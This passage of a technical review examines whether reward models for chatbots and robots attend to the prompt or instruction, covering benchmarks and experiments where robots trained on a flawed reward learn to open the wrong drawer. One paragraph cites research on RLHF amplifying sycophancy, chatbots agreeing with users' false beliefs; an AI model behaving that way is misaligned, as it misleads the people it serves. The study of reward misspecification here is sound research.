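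In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues took pairs from SHP and added copies with the preference reversed. They appended a request for the shortest or longest possible answer to each copy's prompt, whichever fitted the new label. The same two responses now appeared under prompts that called for opposite rankings, so a model that ignored the prompt could not get both right. Ordinary training still produced a model dominated by its prompt-free gap, with a strong preference for the responses that annotators had originally rejected. They attribute this to length being easier to learn than the original preferences. Contradictory examples may therefore not be enough to make a model use the prompt if a simple feature dominates learning, at least in a small model.

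RewardBench accuracy in this experiment was 46.4 per cent with ordinary training and 51.6 per cent with the new rule, close to the 52.0 per cent from training on the original pairs alone. The rule worked largely by prioritizing the original pairs, so the gain in accuracy is not strong evidence that the model learned to follow the added requests.

The main experiments used larger models and standard data. The comparison method, RRM, adds to the training set artificial pairs with mismatched prompts and responses. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

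| Starting model and training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Small prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B, 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B, SHP | 55 | 58 | 64 |

The rule gained 9 or 10 points over ordinary training and 5 or 6 over RRM in every case. Reward models trained with it also picked better responses for a chatbot. When the reward model chose the best of 32 responses to each prompt, the chatbot's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison with a reference model, was 35.8 per cent with the ordinary reward model, 41.1 with RRM and 44.7 with the new rule. When the team instead trained the chatbot on the best and worst responses, the win rates were 30.5, 39.5 and 40.6. The last two are too close to separate, given the variation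 between runs.

These gains are substantial, but they don't establish that the models use the prompt more. RewardBench compares responses to the same prompt, so a model could improve just by losing a bias towards longer responses. Repeating the swap test on the retrained models would give more direct evidence.

### When a general preference becomes an error

Some qualities deserve credit under almost any prompt. For example, an answer that invents a court case is worse than one that doesn't, whatever the legal question. A perfect reward model would therefore have some non-zero prompt-free gaps, so the ideal that Mao and colleagues describe, a preference that depends solely on prompt-related information, is too strict.

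A general preference causes an error when it outweighs what the prompt requires, as the bias toward video M did in the drawer example. A large prompt-free gap causes no ranking errors if the prompt-related gap is larger whenever the prompt calls for the other response. The size of the prompt-free gap alone therefore can't diagnose a fault, and testing for a preference reversal is more direct.

The risk is greatest for qualities that are good for some prompts and bad for others. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, pairs a terse, formal definition of armed robbery with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. A reward model that always prefers the same style will choose the wrong response for one of these prompts.

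Refusals are a similar case. A polite refusal is often the better response to a harmful request, although it may contain little about the request itself. A reward model that generally preferred refusals would rank responses correctly for many harmful requests but fail on harmless ones. Rewarding whichever response best matches the topic of the prompt would favour the harmful answers. Lu and colleagues found that safe refusals could look off-topic by their measure, and they turned off their extra training signal when the chosen response looked much less relevant than the rejected one.

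### Robots that fall back on familiar tasks

Robot policies, which choose actions instead of scoring them, can have a similar problem. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Vision Overrides Language* that developers often record demonstrations of only a few of the tasks possible in a scene, so the policy can guess the task from the camera image.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy called π0.5 succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time with the command and still succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time without it. In the part of LIBERO where the scene stays the same and only the goal changes, removing the command cut success from 98.0 to 10.2 per cent. The policy needed the command where the image couldn't reveal the task, which suggests that the data are one reason it neglects the command elsewhere.

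The team's benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives new but feasible commands in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2 per cent of the time and the old training task 60.9 per cent of the time. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new task 0.4 per cent of the time and the old one 78.6 per cent. Inability to do the new tasks explains only some of these failures. In one group of tasks, removing the object used in the old task raised average success across three policies from 20 to 40 per cent.

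Fang and colleagues also varied the training data for a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and tested it on four other tasks, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 attempts with no demonstrations of the other tasks, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. Some of that gain may come from learning the movements rather than the meaning of the command, since demonstrations teach both.

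## Do robot reward models follow the instruction?

Most of the stronger robot reward models can tell when an instruction describes a quite different task. They do much worse when only one detail of the instruction changes, and they most often get the object wrong.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020), includes an early check. The group recorded 610,608 short episodes in which one person typed a request and another carried it out in simulated rooms of toys and furniture. To make its agents behave more like the people, the group drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. In one episode, changing a colour word in the request removed most of the reward.

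A grounded reward model should behave this way, and a model that ignored the request could not. But one episode can't show how often the model gets such changes right. A score that moved up or down at random with every edit would still fall about half the time. The new request might also have been easy to reject, for instance if the room contained nothing of the new colour. Measuring a success rate requires many videos, several kinds of edit and a known chance level.

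### The same videos under other instructions

RoboValue, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, has all of these. It covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world. Operators steered the robots with handheld virtual-reality controllers and recorded 2,792 test videos, including failed attempts. For the instruction tests, the team rescored the successful videos, unchanged, under other instructions. A model gets credit for a video only if its score rises more under the true instruction than under any alternative.

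The team also measured how well each model distinguishes success from failure. They paired successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task and counted how often the successful one ended with the higher score. Both attempts have the same instruction, so a model can do well using the video alone.

The table gives results as percentages for eight of the models. Flora is a robot reward model that grades partial outcomes. GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Argon (Google) and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) are general models that the team prompted to estimate progress. Robo-Dopamine estimates how much closer to the goal one moment is than another, and is the only model in the table that also receives a demonstration of the task.

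| Model | Success against failure | Cross-task instructions | Minimal-edit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 90.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 | 83.7 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1 | 79.0 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 88.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 70.4 | 46.7 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.3 | 82.0 | 29.3 |
| RoboReward-8B | 31.3 | 28.9 | 12.8 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 86.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
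| Random scores | about 50 | 9.9 | 21.5 |
| Constant scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constant scores get zero throughout because a tie never counts as a win.

Flora and Robometer score almost the same on cross-task instructions but 40 points apart on minimal edits, where Robometer is only 8 points above random scoring. Robometer does worse on minimal edits because they are closer to the correct instruction. The number of alternative instructions can't explain the drop, because a model has to beat more of them in the cross-task test, which makes that test harder to pass by guessing.

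Many of the other models did even worse. Liu and colleagues report 24 sets of results, counting a model twice if they tested it both with and without a demonstration. In 13 of these sets, accuracy on minimal edits was lower than random scores would achieve.

In scenes with different lighting, clutter and appearance, the gap between Robometer's cross-task and minimal-edit accuracy widened. Its cross-task accuracy was 91.1 per cent, while its minimal-edit accuracy was 20.3 per cent, about the level of random scoring. Flora's minimal-edit accuracy hardly changed, at 69.6 per cent.

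Larger models were not reliably better. Minimal-edit accuracy fell from 56.0 to 46.2 per cent between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of RynnValue, and from 31.3 to 25.6 per cent when TOPReward used a 32-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion one. But accuracy rose from 9.2 to 13.6 per cent from the smaller to the larger version of VLAC, another progress model.

### No response or the wrong response

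The next table separates models that gave both instructions the same score from models that scored the wrong one higher. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which the true instruction scored higher than one type of edit, with the percentage of ties in brackets. With random scores, the true instruction would score higher in half of these comparisons and almost never tie.

| Model | Object | Action | Placement | Constraint |
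|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 80.8 (0) | 95.4 (0) | 88.2 (0) | 99.3 (0) |
| RynnValue-4B | 78.7 (0) | 93.5 (0) | 87.5 (0) | 75.5 (0) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0 (0.5) | 89.8 (0) | 87.7 (0) | 86.1 (0.5) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.5 (9.5) | 94.2 (0.2) | 86.1 (5.2) | 90.6 (4.8) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.2 (11.1) | 94.1 (0.3) | 86.9 (5.6) | 90.6 (3.3) |
| Robometer-4B | 54.3 (0) | 84.8 (0) | 71.0 (0) | 72.2 (0) |
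| RoboFAC-7B | 36.1 (0) | 28.2 (0) | 26.1 (0) | 42.1 (0) |
| RoboReward-8B | 35.5 (50.2) | 42.0 (44.4) | 47.1 (41.7) | 62.7 (28.0) |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 8.7 (72.1) | 20.5 (64.5) | 10.2 (73.1) | 14.1 (70.9) |

Robo-Dopamine is the clearest case of a model that does not respond to the instruction. Its gain is the same for the true and edited instructions in about two thirds to three quarters of comparisons, depending on the edit. When the gain differs, it favours the true instruction between 31 and 58 per cent of the time, so even these differences carry little information about the goal.

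The model tracks the robot's progress closely, even though it hardly uses the instruction. When Liu and colleagues played successful videos forwards and then backwards, its scores rose and fell nearly as they should, with an average rank correlation of 0.94.

In fairness to Robo-Dopamine, the demonstration already shows it the goal. These tests changed the instruction but not the demonstration, so the two inputs conflicted, and a model that relied on the demonstration would appear insensitive to the goal. Swapping the demonstration while keeping the video and the text fixed would show whether Robo-Dopamine follows the demonstration instead. However, a demonstration does not force a model to ignore the text. VLAC-8B also received one, and it tied in less than 1 per cent of comparisons for every type of edit, though it won only 46 to 68 per cent.

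This matters when a developer keeps the same demonstration and changes the command, because the reward would often be the same for both goals. A developer who records a new demonstration for every task may never need the text.

RoboReward-8B also ties often, but when it does not, it favours the true instruction in 71 per cent of object edits, 76 per cent of action edits, 81 per cent of placement edits and 87 per cent of constraint edits. These figures may overstate how well it follows the instruction, since they cover only the cases where the edit was enough to change a grade. They still suggest that the model has some real grounding that its five-grade output obscures. Having only five grades probably also contributes to its score of 31.3 per cent on telling success from failure, because two attempts with the same grade count as a miss. Flora also grades outcomes, but its score is the average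 grade weighted by the model's probabilities, and it never ties in this test.

RoboFAC-7B, which converts assessments of the robot's performance into scores, never gives the correct and wrong instructions the same score, so its score always responds to the edit. But it scores the wrong instruction higher about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though it separates success from failure in 72.6 per cent of pairs.

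### Why objects are harder than actions

Ten of the 17 models tested without a demonstration did better than random scores on minimal edits. Nine of those ten did worse on object edits than on the other three types. The tenth, RynnValue-4B, did slightly worse on constraint edits than on object edits.

Robometer wins 84.8 per cent of comparisons when the edit changes the action, but only 54.3 per cent, close to chance, when it changes the object. That fits the drawer results from Luo and colleagues, where Robometer's scores distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup but not one drawer from another. RoboValue shows the same weakness across dozens of tasks, including some on real robots.

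A likely reason is that changing the action changes what the whole movement should look like. For example, the arm ends in a different place when hanging a mug than when standing it on a table. Hanging a different object may involve much the same movement, and the difference takes up only a small part of the picture. To use the noun, the model has to find the named object and check that it is the one in the gripper.

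Object errors account for much of the lost accuracy even in the best models. Flora fails the minimal-edit test on 30.5 per cent of videos, and nearly two thirds of those failures include a loss to the object edit. The share is nearly three quarters for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A model passes a video only if it wins all four comparisons. GPT-6.1 Sol wins 83 per cent of individual comparisons but passes 46.7 per cent of videos, and Robometer wins 71 per cent but passes 29.3 per cent. The video pass rate is the relevant figure for a reward that has to pick out one goal from several plausible ones, since a single confusion can reward the wrong task. If a developer knows that the robot's usual mistake is to put the right object in the wrong place, the win rate on placement edits is more informative.

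### What one demonstration changed

ProcVLM-2B, a small model that estimates progress through the stages of a task, improved more than any other model when given a demonstration. Liu and colleagues adapted its parameters with one demonstration of each task. Its accuracy rose from 14.4 to 51.4 per cent on minimal edits and from 20.0 to 59.7 per cent on cross-task instructions. On object edits, its win rate rose from 48.5 to 80.5 per cent, and the ties disappeared.

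The adapted ProcVLM kept part of its improvement when the robot or the surroundings changed. Without further adaptation, it scored 45.4 per cent on minimal edits with a different robot, compared with 17.7 per cent for the unadapted model, and 39.3 per cent in different surroundings, compared with 16.1 per cent.

The result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned from the demonstration what the words refer to, such as which object on the table is the figurine. Or it may have learned to give larger gains under a sentence it saw during adaptation, whatever the video showed. Only the true instruction came with the demonstration, so familiarity alone could give it a larger gain than the edited instructions in some comparisons.

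The team also asked the same model to describe the step the robot was performing. The score for how well its descriptions matched the correct step rose only from 23.7 to 24.2 after adaptation. This gives some reason for caution, because a model that had become much better at relating words to the robot's actions might also have described them better. However, describing a step is a different skill from scoring a finished video.

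Testing whether the model's ranking of two videos reverses when the instruction changes would help distinguish between the explanations. For the table-tidying task, a tester could record a second video in which the robot swaps the destinations of the figurine and the computer mouse, then score both videos under both instructions. If the model only favours the familiar sentence, there is no reason to expect it to score the second video higher than the first when the instruction asks for the swap.

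VLAC-8B gained much less from a demonstration, which it receives as an extra input with no change to its parameters. Its accuracy rose from 13.6 to 18.4 per cent on minimal edits but fell from 35.8 to 34.9 per cent on cross-task instructions.

### Naming the other object on the table

RoboValue's object edits differ in difficulty because only some of the substituted objects are in the scene. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, removed that variation by generating 500 simulated videos in which a robot moves one of two objects on a table. The videos use 25 types of object and random backgrounds. They scored each video twice, once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that named the other object. Under the second instruction, the robot performs the movement perfectly but on the wrong object.

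The correct scores are unusually clear. A motion planner controlled the robot, so every recorded step advanced the correct task. The team also used the simulator's records to confirm that the gripper never approached the other object, even when the camera angle made it look close. The estimated progress should therefore rise throughout under the correct instruction and never rise under the wrong one.

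In the table below, the first two number columns show the share of each video during which estimated progress was rising. The last column shows the average final progress under the correct instruction minus the average peak under the wrong one. A perfect model would score 1. LRM, R²VLM and SOLE-R1 are also reward models trained to estimate progress. ARS, the team's own system, uses a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and no extra reward training.

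| System | Rising, correct instruction (%) | Rising, wrong object named (%) | Final progress minus wrong-object peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 90.8 | 8.2 | 0.90 |
| TOPReward-32B | 72.3 | 61.7 | 0.76 |
| Robometer | 97.8 | 76.0 | 0.37 |
| LRM | 15.9 | 10.7 | 0.37 |
| SOLE-R1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 0.27 |
| R²VLM | 79.1 | 81.6 | −0.05 |

Robometer's progress scores rose 76 per cent of the time even when the instruction named an object the robot never touched. Under the correct instruction, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with time, so a developer who checked only whether they rose during successful videos would have rated the model nearly perfect. R²VLM did even worse. Its scores rose slightly more often with the wrong object than with the correct one, and their peak with the wrong object was higher than the final score with the correct one.

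LRM's low figure in the second column is misleading. LRM outputs one of 11 values, and its estimates seldom changed under either instruction, so it avoided false progress mainly by reporting little progress at all. Hu and colleagues include the final column because rising time also misses estimates that are wrongly high throughout. In their example, a model estimates 0.99 from start to finish under the wrong instruction. It passes the test of rising time because its estimate never rises, even though 0.99 means almost complete and the robot hasn't begun the task.

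These measures count every increase, however small. If increases of 0.01 or less are ignored, TOPReward's probability scores rise 4.5 per cent of the time under the wrong instruction and 29.6 per cent under the correct one. Robometer's estimates still rise 69 per cent of the time under the wrong instruction, so its false progress does not come from tiny fluctuations. TOPReward's gap of 0.76 also depends on using probabilities. The gap is 0.13 with log-probabilities on a linear scale, which TOPReward's original definition uses.

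The ARS results show that the videos contain enough information to avoid most of these errors. In ARS, one agent chooses which moments of the video to inspect closely and lists the relevant events. A second agent, working in a separate context, checks that list against the frames and then assigns progress. When ARS corrected Robometer's estimates, the share of time that estimated progress rose fell from 76.0 to 8.5 per cent under the wrong instruction, but only from 97.8 to 89.9 per cent under the correct one.

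ARS's larger model explains only part of its advantage. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the same nominal size as Robometer, ARS cut the false rising time to 37.5 per cent and widened the gap to 0.63. The comparison is imperfect because the two start from different base models, and the team that designed the test also designed ARS. In its current form, ARS also can't supply rewards while the robot is moving, because it is slow (about 25 model calls per video on a set of longer videos) and uses later frames to interpret earlier ones.

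### Rewording without changing the goal

The tests so far change the goal and check whether the score changes with it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead rewords the instruction while keeping the goal the same. Its benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 videos of real robots with known progress labels and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine for each video. Some paraphrases change the vocabulary, some change the sentence structure, and others change how the instruction expresses the action and its goal.

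Jeung and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instruction caused large changes in the scores given by commercial and open vision-language models, sometimes enough to change the rating of the same behaviour from failure to success. The changes grew as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced them. Reward models trained specifically on robot videos were much more stable.

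A model can be fragile in this way without ignoring the goal, and vice versa. The invented scores below are for a video of a robot putting a mug on a shelf.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the shelf | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Place the mug on the shelf | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Put the bowl on the shelf | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Model A ignores the instruction, so it passes the paraphrase test perfectly and fails the object test. Model B is fragile, since its score drops by 0.20 when the verb changes but the task doesn't, but it still scores both correct instructions well above the wrong one. Model C is stable under rewording, but it scores the instruction with the wrong object higher than the correct ones.

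The stability of the dedicated reward models is therefore hard to interpret by itself. They may have learned to recognise the same goal in different words, or their scores may depend less on the instruction, however it is worded. A model that ties as often as Robo-Dopamine would probably look very stable. RoboValue gives some reason not to treat stability as evidence of grounding. When given no demonstration, Flora and RynnValue-4B were the only dedicated reward models to beat all three commercial judges on minimal edits, although dedicated models as a group did better on RoboRMBench. This comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks may not cover the same models.

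If a rewording lowers every video's score by the same amount, the ranking under that instruction doesn't change. The shift matters mainly when a developer uses a fixed success threshold or compares scores across instructions. A model that misreads the object, however, can rank the wrong behaviour first, and lowering the threshold won't correct that. Rewording can also cause ranking errors if it affects some videos more than others.

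The robot policy π0.5 relies too much on the scene in some cases and on the exact words in others. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, it completed about half of the standard LIBERO tasks with no command at all. Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that it turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

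Cui reduced the fragility without retraining the policy by having a language model rewrite each command according to rules drawn from phrasings that had worked. On LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had trained on, the success rate rose from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent. Similar rewriting might make a reward model that is sensitive to phrasing more consistent, but it would do little for one that gives the same score whichever object the instruction names.

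## What happens when a robot is trained on a reward that misreads the instruction?

A policy learns to repeat whatever earns a high score, so a reward model that misreads the instruction can teach the robot the wrong task. In the most detailed experiment so far, robots trained on Robometer became better at opening the drawer named in the command, but they also became more likely to open a different drawer, by about the same amount. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in errors.

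### Earlier evidence from games and a real robot

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents in three games that give a reward only for reaching a goal. They added rewards from models that measure how similar an agent's behaviour is to a written instruction. In Minigrid, a navigation game, the agent scored 24.9 without these extra rewards, 12.4 with a reward model called Pixl2R, and 19.4 with another called ELLM-. An agent with a bonus for exploring new situations and no reward model scored 55.5.

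Similarity is a poor guide when a small change in wording changes the goal. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which share most of their words but call for different actions. An agent that takes the wrong pill may get a false positive, a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. A false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does fulfil it.

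To compare the harm from missing and false rewards, the team started with error-free rewards and either removed some or added small ones for reaching the wrong places on the map. The false rewards harmed learning more than the missing ones. This fits the intuition that an agent can keep searching when a reward is missing, but must unlearn what it learned from a false one.

A reward model can do well on held-out data and still lower the score of an agent trained with it. In Crafter, a survival game, 98 per cent of the held-out examples that Pixl2R accepted did fulfil the instruction, but the agent trained with it scored 9.4, against 16.8 for one without the extra reward. A learning agent produces behaviour unlike the held-out examples, so its reward model can make more mistakes. Some of the loss may also have come from the instructions, which were a fixed sequence that didn't cover events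 such as a zombie attack.

The team's remedy, BiMI, gives a reward once, and only when the similarity passes a strict threshold. It also gives smaller rewards for instructions that the agent seems to fulfil suspiciously often. With Pixl2R, BiMI tripled the Minigrid score to 37.5 but lowered the Crafter score to about 8. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

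Liang and colleagues saw similar errors on a real robot arm. They trained an existing policy to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a table. Its success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with rewards from RoboReward, and to 85 per cent with rewards from their own model, Robometer. RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. They report that the robot learned to avoid moving the wrong object when trained with Robometer.

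Luo and colleagues found that Robometer could reinforce the same mistake. The two results may be compatible, because a bowl probably looks quite different from much of the clutter around it, while the drawers in Luo and colleagues' task differ mainly in position.

### Training on the drawer task

To succeed, the robot had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not complete the task and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further.

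The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. It succeeded in 88 of 512 test attempts, opened the upper drawer instead in 72, and failed in some other way in the remaining 352.

Luo and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward for each attempt was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the last of eight video frames. In the control runs, the reward was the fraction of the required distance that the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator. The team counted outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, so Robometer's errors could not affect the count.

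The table gives the average changes in percentage points, from a starting point of 17.2 per cent successes and 14.1 per cent wrong-object failures.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

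Robometer training added 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the control did (95 per cent interval 5.4 to 13.0). Every Robometer run added at least 9.2 points, and no control run added more than 4.1. Three more runs with each reward brought the average difference to 8.3 points. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so it caused the extra failures.

The training method published by Liang and colleagues penalises the robot for each time step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. Luo and colleagues tested this threshold on 4,464 attempts from a related drawer experiment. The probability passed 0.6 in 89 per cent of the wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of the successes. It also did so about 60 steps sooner on average in the wrong-object failures, in attempts of up to 300 steps. The robot therefore received a smaller time penalty for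 opening the wrong drawer.

The effect was smaller for a second starting policy, tested on a different cabinet layout. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training with a version of the completion signal raised success by 13.3 and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. This policy is a less clean starting point because it had already been trained on learned rewards.

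Luo and colleagues traced the new mistakes by comparing attempts from the same random seeds before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that had originally failed in some way other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

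### Trials on a Franka robot

The team ran the policies from the first experiment on a Franka Research 3 robot arm without further training, using a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and 40 trials of each of six trained policies, three trained on Robometer and three on the completion signal.

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
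| Before training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| After Robometer training | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| After training on the completion signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |

After Robometer training, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than it completed the task. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the interval for that difference is wide (4.2 to 25.0 points) but excludes zero. The difference in success is too small to distinguish from zero with this many trials.

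### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training a robot on a reward model, a developer would normally check that the model separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

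On the 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was only 0.539, close to chance, and against the other failures it was 0.914. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{number of wrong-object failures}}{\text{number of all failures}}$$

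Here λ, the weight on wrong-object failures, is 72/424, or about 0.17, so the overall AUROC is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored the wrong-object failure higher than the success. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

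The overall AUROC does reveal the fault once wrong-object failures are common. In the 4,464 attempts that Luo and colleagues used to test the 0.6 threshold, these made up 46 per cent of all failures, and the overall AUROC was 0.603. But by then the policies had already been choosing behaviours that Robometer scored highly. A developer who wants an earlier warning has to calculate AUROC separately for each kind of failure.

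### When training makes an outcome more common

The other usual check is that success rises during training. That check passed here because an outcome can become more common without scoring higher than a success, as long as it scores higher than the attempts it replaces.

The reason lies in how optimisation changes probabilities. Developers often maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is usually proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt τ, and let r(τ) be its reward. The ideal solution is

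$$\pi_k(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{k\,r(\tau)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{k\,r}\big]}$$

where k is the strength of optimisation, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. The exponential multiplies the probability of each attempt by more when its reward is higher, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For small k, the share p(c) of attempts with outcome c becomes approximately

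$$p_k(c) \approx p_0(c)\big[1 + k(\bar r_c - \bar r)\big]$$

where r̄_c is the average reward for that outcome and r̄ is the average over all attempts. The outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if responses that agree score higher on average than responses that correct the user. They also show that the size of the change depends on how varied the starting behaviour is, so a chatbot that almost never agrees with a false belief before optimisation will change little.

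On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, then with k = 1 successes would rise from 17 to 23 per cent of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14 to 18 per cent, while the other failures would fall from 69 to 58 per cent. Robometer scores successes highest, but wrong-object failures would still become more common because they score far above the other failures.

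Luo and colleagues did this calculation with the actual scores, choosing k to match the increase in reward from training. It gave a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. In the eight Robometer runs, the average rises were 10.0 points in success and 10.2 points in wrong-object failures. The formula can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while real training can also create new ones, so an exact match would be surprising.

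With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. The team also ran restricted experiments in which the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one drawer run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The success rate would have revealed this problem, but not the one in the main experiment.

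Stopping training early limits the increase in wrong-object failures but also loses most of the gain in success. From the second starting policy, 10 rounds of Robometer training increased wrong-object failures by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points, while 40 rounds increased them by 3.8 and 8.4 points.

Training on a learned reward does not always increase wrong-object failures. They clearly increased in 11 of the 20 restricted runs, which covered two tasks and two reward models. In the drawer task, they increased in all five runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction.

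### Predicting the result on a stacking task

If the growth rule is right, it should predict where training will go wrong before training starts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or a similar red. Stacking the decoy instead counted as a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so when it stacked the decoy, it could have stacked the target instead. Choosing one position more often meant choosing the other less, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

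Robometer also gave higher rewards for stacking whichever cube was in the second position. When the similar red decoy was there, it gave an average of 0.67 for stacking the decoy and 0.55 for stacking the target. When the cubes swapped places, the target got 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. The rule therefore predicted more wrong-object failures only when the decoy was in the second position.

With the blue decoy, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot had stacked. The policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, so training on a mixture of the two combined their effects. The combined scores were higher for the target's position, and the rule predicted no increase.

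| Position of the target | Decoy | Predicted increase in wrong-object failures | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Similar red | Yes | 20 | 69 |
| Second | Similar red | No | 18 | 0 |
| First | Similar red or blue | No | 18 | 0 |

All three predictions held. In the arrangement where wrong-object failures had increased, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them, so Robometer was again at fault. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 per cent, so a developer who tested only one of those two could have concluded that the reward model was sound.

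The same comparison can also be run as a check before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by its outcome and scores it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training is likely to make them more common. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Luo and colleagues applied it to full training in nine studies. Its prediction was correct in all nine, and they made seven of the predictions in advance.

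It is difficult to decide which attempts compete with each other. When the target was in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52 on average, while all attempts averaged 0.34. The comparison that worked for the drawers would have predicted more wrong-object failures, but these failures disappeared. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because they had already swapped the cubes and seen that the policy chose by position. On an unfamiliar task, a developer would need both the reward model's scores and a similar test of the policy.

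A physical robot has no simulator to label its attempts, but a person can label a few hundred videos. On the 120 Franka trials of the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have given a warning on real video too.

### Subtracting the score for the other drawer

A simple fix would be to score each video under two commands, one for the requested drawer and one for the distractor (the upper drawer), and subtract the second score from the first. This removes any credit that depends only on the video, such as credit for smooth movement. If the reward model associated each command with the correct drawer even weakly, successes would tend to have a larger difference than failures.

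Luo and colleagues tested this on the 3,584 rescored attempts described earlier. Subtracting the upper-drawer score made the ranking worse. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures fell from 0.58 using the original command's score to 0.19 using the difference.

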